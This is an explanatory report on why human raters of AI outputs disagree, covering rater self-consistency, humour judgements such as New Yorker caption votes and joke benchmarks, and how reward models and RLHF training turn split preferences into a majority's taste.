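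Dsouza and Kovatchev's students disagreed on mostly different items when they scored replies than when they compared them. The correlation between an item's disagreement in the two formats was only 0.2, which complicates the idea that some pairs are simply divisive. But with just two students per item, chance strongly affects which items show disagreement, so the correlation would be low even if some items really did divide people more than others.

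### How often raters repeat their own choice

If raters disagree because they have stable but different preferences, each rater should make the same choice when shown the same pair again. Few preference datasets include such repeats.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often raters agreed with their own earlier judgments. Participants supplied questions they had asked ChatGPT and compared two new answers, only one of which drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of their comparisons without seeing their original judgments. They preferred the same answer in 68% of these comparisons. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

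That is a low rate for people judging answers to their own questions. But the sample is small. Even if the 75 judgements were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Some people may also have switched to a tie rather than to the other reply. Because of this result, the researchers tested their reward model only on pairs that people had called much better or much worse.

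With repeats, a developer can put numbers on the split between random error and differences in taste. Suppose each rater has a settled preference between two replies but sometimes picks the other one by mistake. Let A be the agreement between raters and W the rate at which one rater repeats a choice. The share of rater pairs who really prefer the same reply is then

q = (A + W − 1) / (2W − 1)

When raters agree with one another 73% of the time, q, the share of pairs who have the same underlying preference, depends on how often raters repeat their own choices. If they also repeat their choices 73% of the time, q is 100% and all the disagreement is random error. If they repeat them 85% of the time, q is 83%, so about one pair in six has different preferences. If they always repeat them, q is 73% and all the disagreement comes from different preferences.

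The calculation needs both rates for the same comparisons, with the same options. It is inaccurate if raters remember their first answers, because that makes their views look more settled than they are. It also counts a shared bias as a preference that everyone holds.

### The same text with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues checked two existing datasets for raters who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful prompts are, both on scales of roughly 100 points. The researchers used software that compares the meaning of texts to find near-identical items scored by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart.

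By that standard, raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). In one PRISM exchange, a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help. The same rater saw this exchange three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for ways to bypass a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Both percentages include pairs with real differences. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the two replies were not identical. The 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people, and four of those pairs differ in substance. In one, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details it keeps, so a careful rater might well find the second more harmful. On the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent,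 scores differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of cases and by more than 30 points in 16.7%.

Ratings of the equivalent pairs also showed two kinds of instability. Between two wordings of a question about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the averages were nearly the same (48.2 and 49.3) because the individual changes cancelled out. With the reactor prompts, 24% changed their score by that much, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7 because many raters reacted to the wording in the same direction, which is a shared bias.

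A robustness check at the same similarity threshold produced a much higher rate for PRISM, with 54.9% of 43,933 pairs inconsistent. This larger pool may include different replies to the same prompt, which a rater would have good reason to score differently. Ghafouri and colleagues also state that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, a figure that seems to come from the larger pool and is hard to reconcile with the main result of 19.9%. The smaller set of near-identical exchanges is the better measure of raters' consistency with themselves.

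### What happens after dropping inconsistent raters

When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If inconsistency were only random error, the two halves should have had similar averages.

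The published percentage may overstate the effect of dropping the less consistent raters. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and compared their verdicts with those of panels drawn from everyone. Of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, the verdict changed on 17 when they used only the more consistent half of raters and on 11 when they used only the less consistent half. These add up to 28, or 18.7% of the prompts, so the published percentage may combine the two tests. If it does, dropping the less consistent half alone changes the verdict on about 11% of prompts.

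The way this part of the study measured consistency is also a problem. It compared how much a rater's scores varied among prompts about the same kind of harm with how much they varied in random groups of that rater's scores. It didn't test whether raters gave a repeated item the same score. Under this measure, a rater who gave 20 to a mild prompt about self-harm and 90 to a dangerous one would look inconsistent, and a rater who scored every prompt by its topic alone would look perfectly consistent. Dropping raters on this basis could remove some of those who are best at telling mild prompts from dangerous ones.

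Ghafouri and colleagues describe it as an open question whether filtering improves a reward model. They also found no easy way to screen raters in advance, because age, education, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of the differences in consistency between raters.

### Missing and improvised preferences

Survey researchers found that people's answers can be unstable long before AI developers did. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions at another time. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, and survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. They are common when people want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers can change greatly when a survey adds "I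 don't know" as an option.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose A over B but give B the higher score, or respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate. One PRISM rater scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Perhaps the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

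Dsouza and Kovatchev's students similarly contradicted themselves on 12% of pairs, giving one reply a higher score when rating the two separately but choosing the other in a direct comparison. Two different students chose opposite replies in direct comparisons on 19% of pairs, so students contradicted themselves almost two-thirds as often as they contradicted each other. The students did the scoring and the comparisons at different times, though, so the change of format may not explain all of their self-contradictions.

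To estimate how often each explanation applies, Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. They attributed 25 (57%) to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to failures of the rating process (such as not reading the reply) and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

The 57% is a share of those 44 contradictions, not of all ratings. The 25 non-attitudes are less than 4% of the 683 pairs in the main analysis, and the greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 would account for three of them. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers. They also relied on their own judgement, labelling a case a non-attitude largely when they could think of no reasonable preference about the text. This helps explain why all 18 contradictions about greetings, thanks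 and similar exchanges got that label.

Non-attitudes and constructed preferences would call for different responses. Asking again about a greeting won't reveal a preference the rater doesn't have, so a developer might leave such items out. A rater who wavers over a neutral answer about Kanye West may have two real considerations in mind, balance and usefulness, and asking about each separately might bring out both.

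### Different readings of "helpful"

Raters can also be consistent with themselves and still disagree with one another because they interpret the instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another easy to act on. Repeating the item won't expose the problem, since each rater will apply the same meaning again. Researchers can interview raters about how they understood the instructions, or look for items that two groups rate differently even though they otherwise judge alike. A developer who mistakes different interpretations for different values may build a personalised model when clearer instructions would have been enough.

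More detailed instructions also have drawbacks. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, classified television programmes by their level of violence. In pursuit of high agreement, the team ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights. Few viewers would have accepted that classification, even though the raters agreed on it.

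Kraus and Kroll recommend matching raters' instructions to the task. Counting how many times a name appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is an error. Classifying pictures allows some reasonable disagreement even with good guidelines. Identifying sexist or political language depends on the rater's own experience and beliefs. For such tasks, they would rely on raters' ordinary understanding of the words and keep the disagreements as data.

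### The case for inattention

A simpler explanation for much of this is that raters don't always pay attention. Someone who scores hundreds of replies may score a greeting almost at random. Four of the 44 PRISM contradictions look careless. In one, a chatbot only repeated the user's words, and the same rater gave the reply 91 once and 50 another time. Kraus and Kroll count inattention and unclear guidelines as noise, which developers can reduce with training, short sessions and a pilot study.

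Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and judge clear-cut items consistently, and that it varies with the wording and the type of content. This is reasonable evidence that the problem isn't just a few careless people, but it does less to rule out brief lapses by otherwise careful ones. An attention check catches someone who isn't reading at all but can easily miss someone who skims one reply in ten. People are probably most likely to skim greetings, where Ghafouri and colleagues found most of the non-attitudes.

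Random lapses are a less likely explanation for the reactor results, because they would have raised scores as often as they lowered them, and the average fell by 15 points when the wording changed. But inattention could still have caused a shared bias if raters skimmed both prompts, noticed the word "alarms" in one and missed the equivalent phrase in the other.

Raters can be fairly steady when the question is clearer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two replies were, then judged some of the pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. No score changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. They also gave the top score in 46 of 48 checks with identical replies, so they were evidently paying attention. However, one point is a quarter of the distance from 1 to 5, which is more than the 15 points in 100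 that Ghafouri and colleagues counted as inconsistent, so the contrast with PRISM is smaller than it looks.

Inattention probably explains many of the contradictory ratings of trivial exchanges, but no one has tested whether it explains most inconsistency. A direct test would be to give some raters more time or better pay, then check whether they repeat their own choices more often than other raters do.

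### Raters under strain

A rater's judgement might also change with the conditions of the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to stressful or distressing material could gradually alter what raters reward, a change they call a rater-state shift. A distressed rater might, for example, start to favour replies that offer immediate emotional validation over calmer ones. The paper sets out five predictions from this hypothesis and a plan for testing them, but no measurements of raters.

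Such a shift could act as a shared bias. Suppose rested raters choose the more validating of two replies 50% of the time, while distressed raters choose it 70% of the time. If distressed raters make 40% of the judgements, raters choose the more validating reply 58% of the time overall (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70%).

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways psychological strain could affect preference data. Raters might carry it over from other work, such as labelling violent or abusive content for the same company, or they might encounter distressing conversations while comparing replies. Most public evidence of psychological harm concerns content moderation and safety labelling, and much less concerns people who rank chatbot replies.

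Existing datasets are poorly suited to testing whether changes in a rater's state affect their choices. They often record when someone made a judgement, but seldom what that person had read beforehand, how long they had been working or when they last took a break. Having raters repeat the same comparisons at the start and end of a shift would be a reasonable first test, since a change in state should move many people's choices in the same direction.

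## Why do raters disagree so much about humour and other matters of taste?

How funny a joke is depends on the text and on what the reader knows, expects and finds acceptable at that moment, whereas a reply that recommends the wrong algorithm is wrong whoever reads it. The reward model nevertheless gives each joke a single score for all readers.

### What a joke needs from its reader

Many researchers explain jokes with incongruity-resolution theory, which the psychologist Jerry Suls set out in a two-stage form in 1972. The reader notices something that doesn't fit, then finds an interpretation that makes it fit. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cartoon in which a giant amoeba occupies an aeroplane seat and an annoyed man gestures at it. The caption reads, "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two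 seats." The amoeba is the incongruity, and a familiar complaint about passengers who take up too much room resolves it.

Both steps depend on knowledge. Someone who doesn't know that an amoeba has one cell finds the joke less funny, and someone who has never flown may not get it at all. A model that Vural and colleagues had partly trained missed the Superman reference in another cartoon and explained the joke through the word "plane" instead. Human raters also miss references. A rater who picks the other caption for that reason isn't being careless, because the joke isn't funny to that person.

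The theory also implies that a joke is funniest the first time. A rater who already knows the punchline has no mistaken expectation for it to upset, and the same is partly true of a rater who has just read thirty jokes built the same way. This makes self-consistency hard to measure, because showing a rater the same pair of jokes again changes the experience being measured. A joke that depends on a twist probably loses more of its humour on a second reading than one that depends on phrasing, so a rater could sincerely prefer the first on Monday and the second on Thursday.

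Group norms matter because many jokes break a rule. Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorGen*, based a joke-writing system on several theories, including benign violation theory, which holds that people laugh when something breaks a norm and also seems harmless. Groups differ over which norms are serious and what counts as harm. A line about religion may therefore amuse one group, offend another and break no strong norm for a third.

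Mood probably matters as well. A tired or worried rater may find everything less funny. Comparisons cancel some of that out, as they do with harsh raters, but they don't help if a bad mood changes *which* jokes seem funny. Preference data seldom include raters' moods, so the effect of mood looks the same as random error.

### A quarter of a billion votes on cartoon captions

The best evidence on how people judge humour comes from *The New Yorker*, which has run a caption contest since 2005. Each week the magazine publishes a cartoon without a caption, and readers submit about 6,000 captions. Editors remove the offensive and very weak ones. Visitors to a website then rate the rest as unfunny, somewhat funny or funny, and the editors look at those ratings when they choose three finalists.

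Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Humor in AI*, released 284 million ratings of 2.2 million captions from 365 contests. The website shows voters the more promising captions more often, so captions in the top 5% received an average of 821 ratings each, compared with about 85 for those in the bottom half. Because each leading caption has hundreds of ratings, the random error in its average is small.

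Many voters find even the best captions unfunny. When votes are scored 1 for unfunny, 2 for somewhat funny and 3 for funny, the ten best of the 6,000 captions in a contest average 1.82. That average means the share of "unfunny" votes is 18 percentage points higher than the share of "funny" votes, so at least 18% of the votes on these captions were "unfunny" and at most 41% were "funny".

The ranking reliably records average opinion but is a poor guide to what any one person will find funny. Zhang, Jain and colleagues paid workers on Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies, to compare a caption from the top ten with one ranked between 1,000th and 1,009th. The workers chose the higher-ranked caption only about 61% of the time. Some surely had different tastes from people who visit *The New Yorker*'s website for fun, but workers may also have hurried or missed references, and we can't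 tell from this result how much each cause contributed.

Comparing captions in groups of ten should be easier, because the quirks of single captions partly cancel out. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo did improve, from 66.5% to 77.5%, but the workers did slightly worse, at 58% to 59%, perhaps because reading twenty captions is tedious. Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor and a co-author of the paper, got 94% on the same task, but he says people can't always predict what others will find funny, since some jokes fall flat.

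### Five experts against the crowd

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a larger group of experts with the crowd in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*. They recruited five well-known people associated with the contest, including cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts. Each expert judged two pairs of captions from each of 50 contests. One pair was the top-ranked caption and the 1,000th, and the other was the 30th and the 300th.

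The researchers also trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 5,580 caption pairs from 279 other contests, using the crowd's ranking as the right answer. The model read a description of each cartoon, both captions, and an explanation of each caption written by another AI model. The table shows how often each chose the caption the crowd ranked higher.

| Who chose | Far-apart captions | Closer captions |
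|---|---|---|
| Five experts, on average | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Majority of the five experts | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Best single expert | 85.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o with instructions and examples only | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o trained on the crowd's rankings | 82.4% | 63.2% |

Zhou and colleagues state in one place that their model beat the best expert, but their figures contradict this. The model's lead over the average expert is within the margin of error, so a fair conclusion is that it matched the experts at agreeing with the crowd.

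The experts and the model weren't quite doing the same task, though. The experts were told to pick the funnier caption, so they reported their own taste, while the model had learned to predict the crowd's. An expert who chose a subtler joke, knowing the crowd would prefer a broad one, would count as wrong.

How often the experts agreed with one another hints at this. Suppose they differed from the crowd only through random error, so that on every pair each expert was at least as likely to pick the crowd's favourite as the other caption. Two such experts, judging separately, can't be expected to agree with each other more often than they agree with the crowd. If each picks the crowd's favourite with probability *a*, they agree with each other with probability a² + (1 − a)², which never exceeds *a* when *a* is at least one half.

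On the far-apart captions, the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time and with the crowd 78% of the time, which is consistent with random error. On the closer captions, they agreed with one another 68% of the time but with the crowd only 62%, which suggests that they shared a preference for the caption the crowd liked less on some pairs. A majority of the experts sided against the crowd on 17 of the 50 pairs. That is too small a sample to be sure, but some of the 17 probably reflect a real difference between expert and popular taste.

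The rest of the study shows that it is hard to predict how funny an audience will find a caption without the audience's votes, even with a good explanation of the joke. A humour expert judged that explanations by OpenAI's o1-preview captured the point of a caption more than 85% of the time. These explanations helped GPT-4o only a little, and it still ranked only 76% of far-apart pairs correctly.

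Describing the audience to the model helped even less. Zhou and colleagues wrote nine descriptions, including a white female lawyer in her fifties who grew up in New York reading the magazine, and told the model to imagine being each person. The lawyer description gave the best result for GPT-4o, 76.5% compared with 73.5% for no description, but on 200 pairs a three-point difference could easily be chance. Telling the model to be Bob Mankoff made no difference. Only training on the crowd's choices brought the model up to the experts' level.

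### An expert who disagreed with the crowd

Vural and colleagues got very different results for experts. They tested one expert, 21 graduate students and several AI models on captions that had reached the contest's final, and on two sets of pairs modelled on Zhou and colleagues' far-apart and closer captions. They also trained a 72-billion-parameter model to identify what is odd in a cartoon, work out how a caption resolves it and then choose a caption.

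| Who chose | Finalist captions | Far-apart captions | Closer captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| 21 graduate students | 65.6% | 54.7% | 52.3% |
| Trained 72-billion-parameter model | 76.1% | 62.6% | 50.9% |
| OpenAI's o3, without special training | 62.9% | 69.1% | 54.6% |

Vural and colleagues attribute the expert's scores to a known split between editors and the public. They think experts look for originality and craft, while the public votes for jokes that more people can get. This is plausible and fits the hint of a separate expert taste in Zhou and colleagues' closer pairs, but it doesn't explain why five other experts agreed with the crowd on 78% of far-apart pairs while this expert's rate was 60%.

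The small number of questions may explain most of it. The students answered 15 questions of each kind. If the expert did too, 60% is nine right answers and 40% is six. Nine out of 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 80%, and six with a rate from 20% to 64%. Both ranges include the averages for Zhou and colleagues' experts.

Vural and colleagues also write that the expert completed the same items as the AI models, which would mean 350 pairs in each of the last two columns. A score of 40% would then be clearly below chance, and the expert would tend to disagree with the crowd on close calls. A set of 15 questions seems more likely, because the scores are round numbers and a score of 100% on all 385 finalist pairs would be extraordinary for anyone judging jokes.

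Vural and colleagues disclose that their expert belonged to their own team, and they present the expert's scores as a qualitative reference, not a controlled baseline. Mankoff is the only cartoon professional on that team, and he was also the best of the five experts in Zhou and colleagues' study. If he was the expert in both studies, scoring 85% in one and 60% in the other, the gap must come from chance or the choice of pairs rather than a difference between two experts' tastes.

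A perfect score on finalists is less surprising from someone who knows the contest well. Editors pick the finalists, so a person who shares their standards will tend to pick the same captions, and may remember some of them from the magazine. The 21 students, who had neither advantage, did fairly well on finalists and barely better than chance on the rest, even though they came from the researchers' own group and knew something about this line of work.

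The AI models' scores may be more informative than the expert's. Vural and colleagues' model learned from 2,955 ranking questions of the finalist kind. It beat the students and every other model on new questions of that kind, but scored at chance on closer pairs from the crowd's ranking. Zhou and colleagues' model, which learned partly from such closer pairs, got 63% of them right. We would expect this pattern if each model learned the taste reflected in its own training labels. However, the comparison is not clean, because the two studies used different models and test pairs, and one gave its model images while the other gave descriptions.

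Even the finalist labels don't reflect only the editors' taste, because the editors see the crowd's ratings before they choose. Vural and colleagues also describe the finalist task in two different ways, as choosing the crowd's favourite in one passage and as built from finalists in another.

### When a few raters speak for everyone

Most developers have far fewer than 800 votes per joke. Ajayi and Mitra had three volunteers compare 60 pairs of jokes without knowing which model wrote each one, and report that the three agreed 31.7% of the time. If each volunteer had to choose one joke from each pair, this must mean that all three made the same choice on 19 of the 60 pairs. It can't be the average agreement between any two volunteers, because that is always at least a third when three people choose between two options.

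By the formula in the section on costs, that corresponds to 54% agreement between any two raters, which is much closer to chance than to the usual rate for chat replies and summaries. The jokes were hard to choose between because the researchers had deliberately paired good jokes with each other. The estimate is also rough because it comes from only 60 pairs.

The AI judge that Ajayi and Mitra had used to rank jokes agreed with the volunteers' consensus on 35 of 60 pairs (58.3%). They describe this as well above chance, but random guessing would do at least as well about one time in eight. They report a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.41 for the volunteers and the AI judge together, which is hard to reconcile with such low agreement unless the volunteers could also call a tie.

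Professional joke writers don't agree especially well either. In *JEST*, Toplyn and Amir had seven of them, with more than 120 years' combined experience of writing for American television, rate 80 short texts from 0 (not funny) to 3 (very funny). They were asked to rate how funny typical American adults would find each text, not how funny they found it themselves. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.40. One writer's average score was 1.74 and another's was 0.35.

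Toplyn and Amir then based their benchmark on three of the seven writers, chosen because their ratings were spread most evenly across the scale. Alpha rose to 0.68. The share of texts given identical ratings by every writer rose from 20% to 41%, partly because only three ratings had to match instead of seven.

The four writers who dropped out were mostly stricter, but the seven writers also ranked the jokes differently. The average correlation between two writers' rankings, which doesn't depend on how harsh each writer is overall, rose from 0.50 with all seven to 0.72 without those four. Some of this rise may be an artefact, because a writer who gives almost everything a zero leaves little to rank.

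Toplyn and Amir report that the average ratings of the chosen three raters correlated at 0.95 with those of all seven, though this is somewhat inflated because the three are also among the seven. The selection changed the level of the scores more than the order. By majority vote, the full panel found 18% of the texts very funny, while the chosen three found 35% so. Toplyn and Amir think a generous standard suits a chatbot meant to be good company. That is sensible for a product, but later tests on the benchmark will measure how well a model matches three generous writers.

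### Experts, lay readers and other creative writing

Toplyn and Amir chose experts because earlier research had found ordinary people to be poor judges of creative work, AI-written text and transcripts of stand-up comedy. Whether that is a reason to exclude them depends on what the developer wants to know. A reader can be wrong about whether a sonnet scans. But if the developer wants to know what typical adults find funny, it shouldn't dismiss their reactions as unreliable, because those reactions are what it is trying to learn.

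An expert may still predict the average reaction better than one layperson does. Mankoff scored 94% on groups of captions, while the paid workers scored less than 60%, which suggests that this is so. The writers in the JEST study had spent years hearing studio audiences respond to their lines, but nobody played these 80 texts to an audience. Toplyn and Amir considered the laughter of large live audiences the best measure of funniness but ruled it out as too expensive, so the benchmark contains informed guesses about what would make an audience laugh.

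Stories and poems raise the same problem in a milder form. Unlike a joke, a good poem keeps its effect on a second reading, but that effect still depends on what the reader knows and has learned to value. The previous section's figures for stories and for reports on the arts suggest that agreement is low here too. If a developer hires published poets to compare poems, their judgements of technique will be more consistent, but the model will lean towards what published poets like. Ratings from the general public would be noisier and would push the model towards different tastes. The developer therefore has to decide who the poems are for before choosing raters.

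### What happens when one audience's taste is applied to another

An entry to SemEval-2026 Task 1 provides a direct test of how well a model trained on one group's sense of humour works for another. The competition asked teams to build systems that write jokes in English, Spanish or Chinese around a news headline or a set of required words. People then compared the jokes in pairs.

*Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) describes a system that wrote 50 candidate jokes for each prompt, partly because models otherwise tend to repeat a few stock jokes. A second model, trained on human comparisons, then picked the one it predicted an audience would like best. The system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish.

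The second model was built from three collections of preference data: votes on jokes posted to Reddit, the preferences of raters recruited through the data company Scale AI, and 2,543 comparisons from Humor Arena, a website where visitors choose between AI-written one-liners. The table shows how often a model trained on one collection predicted the choices in another, where guessing would give 50%.

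| Trained on | Tested on Reddit votes | Tested on recruited raters | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Recruited raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The model trained on Reddit had the best score in the table for predicting what Reddit users find funny, but it predicted the recruited raters' choices only 52% of the time, about as well as chance. Random error among the recruited raters can't be the main reason, because a model trained on their own choices predicted them 64% of the time.

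The gap may have causes other than different taste. The jokes differed between the collections, and a Reddit post's votes depend partly on when it was posted and how many people saw it. The Reddit model may have learned what gets votes on Reddit, which only partly overlaps with what is funny.

The models judged jokes on 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and dark humour. Tikhonov and Ivanov found that a clear punchline and a subverted expectation helped predict choices in all three collections, while other features mattered only in some. This fits incongruity-resolution theory quite well. People seem to like the same basic mechanism in a joke but differ over the material.

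The competition's scores also suggest that good systems differ little when people judge their jokes. The winning English entry had an Elo rating of 1041. If the average entry was rated 1000, as is common in such rankings, the winner would beat it in about 56% of comparisons.

### Has AI "solved" humour?

Some Anthropic staff reportedly believed they had trained a version of the company's model, Claude, to solve humour. Jacob Coxon, who used to work there, recalled an internal chat channel with the model in which colleagues said, "We've solved it." He told them that they clearly hadn't. *Eggheads at Anthropic Said They Used Claude to "Solve" Humor* (Landymore, 2026) relays the story from a *New York Magazine* interview. The anecdote comes from one critic of the company and mentions no test, so we can't judge who was right.

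The published results support narrower claims. Zhou and colleagues' model learned to predict which of two captions the contest's voters rated higher on average. It matched five experts when the captions' ratings were far apart, but did little better than guessing when they were close. In the JEST study, GPT-5.1 came close to the three writers' ratings, with a weighted kappa of 0.74. But those ratings were the writers' guesses about how American adults would react, and about a quarter of the texts were ordinary sentences that the researchers had included as unfunny examples. Telling those from jokes is much easier than telling a good joke from a very good one.

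Predicting what one particular person will find funny is harder still. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) used records of an online version of Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with a rude or absurd card. People were playing for fun, not as paid raters. In each round, a player saw ten cards and picked the funniest. Five leading models from late 2025 saw the same cards in 4,947 rounds and picked the player's choice 13% to 18% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing.

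Always picking the most popular card would have matched the player's choice in 19% of rounds, more than any of the models did. A prediction program trained on players' choices reached only 20%. This suggests that much of what makes a person pick a card is personal or depends on the moment, though Fettach and colleagues couldn't measure how often a second player would have made the same choice. The models agreed with one another on 21% to 45% of rounds, well above their agreement with people. Players chose cards about politics and identity more often than any model did. Newer models may do better, but we can't tell how much better is possible without knowing how consistent the players are.

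For comparisons between two jokes, there is a way to work out the limit. If two raters agree with probability *g*, and everyone gets the same answer, the share of individual choices that any model can match is at most

[1 + √(2g − 1)] / 2

When raters agree 73% of the time, the limit is 84%, as in the dentist joke. At the 54% agreement implied by Ajayi and Mitra's volunteers, it is about 65%. A more capable model can't exceed this limit, because it comes from disagreement within the audience. The only way around it is to give different people different answers, which requires knowing something about each of them.

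The limit doesn't apply to predicting the majority. In principle, a model could correctly predict which caption most people prefer in every pair. But if 60% of people prefer caption A to caption B, a model that always recommends A gives the other 40% the caption they find less funny.

In 2024 Zhang, Jain and colleagues found that humorous captions written by GPT-4 and Claude fell well short of the best human entries. Those models are now several generations old. The 2026 competition doesn't show whether their successors have caught up, because it compared AI systems only with one another.

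## What does a reward model learn when its raters disagree?

A reward model learns how often raters chose one output over another, but not whether the raters who chose the other output made a mistake or wanted something different. A developer would want to treat those two cases differently.

### When the disagreement is random error

Suppose everyone finds joke A funnier than joke B, but raters sometimes pick B by mistake. At the 73% agreement used in earlier examples, each rater is right about 84% of the time and a majority of three is right about 93% of the time, so collecting more judgements makes the labels more accurate. Even with single judgements, the reward model learns a score gap of ln(84/16), or 1.66. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that tells both jokes equally often, the trained model tells A, the joke everyone prefers, practically every time.

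Researchers sometimes assume this situation when they correct a model's results for human error. In *TripScore* (2025), a project on AI travel planning, two raters agreed 71.7% of the time on judgements with three possible answers. The researchers inferred that each rater was right 83.9% of the time, and used this to convert a model's 60.3% agreement with raters into an estimated 68.9% agreement with the truth. As a check, they calculated how often three raters should all agree, and the result closely matched the observed 59.0%.

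But the check would have given the same result if nobody had made a mistake and 84% of people preferred one answer while 8% preferred each of the others. In that case, the 68.9% would measure agreement with the majority's preference.

### When raters want different things

Now suppose that 60% of raters prefer joke A, 40% prefer joke B, and each rater picks their preferred joke nine times in ten. A wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the pooled comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher by ln(58/42), or about 0.32. If β is 0.1 and the model told both jokes equally often before training, the odds of A to B become about 25 to 1, and the trained model tells A about 96% of the time.

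Thousands more judgements would only confirm the 58%. If each rater gives only one judgement, two very different rater pools could produce the same data.

| Rater pool | Judgements for A | Two raters agree | One rater repeats a choice | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A but picks it only 58% of the time | 58% | 51% | 51% | 0.32 |
| 60% prefer A, 40% prefer B, and all pick their favourite nine times in ten | 58% | 51% | 82% | 0.32 |
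| 16% always pick A, and 84% have no preference and click at random | 58% | 51% | 58% | 0.32 |

A model that tells joke A 96% of the time works well if everyone prefers A, and does no harm if most people don't care. In the divided pool, it gives 40% of people the joke they like less almost every time. Only repeated comparisons would distinguish these cases.

Collecting several votes on each pair can make things worse if the developer keeps only the majority's choice. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that standard methods reduce split votes to a single label in this way. The table shows the effect across many pairs on which raters split 58 to 42.

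| Label for each pair | Labels for A | Score gap | Share of A after training (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote counted separately | 58% | 0.32 | 96% |
| Majority of 3 raters | 62% | 0.49 | 99.2% |
| Majority of 11 raters | 71% | 0.88 | 99.99% |

The larger panels remove the minority's views here, whereas they would remove mistakes if the disagreement were random error. Training on the share of votes for each output avoids exaggerating the gap, which stays at 0.32.

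Even a perfect reward model wouldn't prevent the jump from 58% to 96%, because the next stage of training causes it. At a β of 1, the trained model would tell A 58% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that with no KL penalty, a 51% majority would be enough for the ideal policy to tell A every time. They use the term "preference collapse" for cases where training virtually eliminates a minority's preference.

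The starting model matters too. If it produces B nine times as often as A, then after training with the same reward model and a β of 0.1, it produces A only 74% of the time. With a β of 1, it produces A just 13% of the time, even though most raters chose A. Lopsided starting odds seem to be common. When Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of replies with Llama-2-7B, the starting model often gave one reply almost all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a reply's probability generally shrinks with every word.

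### The limit on accuracy

Disagreement among raters limits how well a reward model can predict individual choices. In the divided pool, a model that always predicts A is right 58% of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible. The same model matches the majority of a five-person panel about 65% of the time, so an accuracy figure means little unless the developer also says whether the model was predicting individual choices or a panel's majority.

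This limit depends on how disagreement is spread across pairs as well as on the agreement rate. The earlier figure of 84% for raters who agree 73% of the time assumes that they split 84 to 16 on every pair. If they all agree on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, the limit is only 73%. OpenAI's InstructGPT reward models, which predicted 72.4% of choices, may therefore have been 11 percentage points below the limit or almost at it.

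*TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which panels of five people compared AI-generated graphic designs, puts one such limit at 74.1%. The paper describes this as one rater's accuracy against the majority of the other four, but its formula gives the share of all five raters who voted with the majority. That share includes the rater's own vote and can't fall below 60%. If all five voted by coin toss, the share would average 69%, so the panels agreed less than 74.1% suggests.

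### Strong preferences count the same as weak ones

Comparisons don't record how strongly a rater prefers one joke to another, so pooled labels can favour the joke that gives less enjoyment overall. Suppose 60% of people enjoy joke A more by one unit, 40% enjoy joke B more by five units, and everyone always picks their favourite. A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score, but telling A instead of B lowers average enjoyment by 1.4 units per person (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4).

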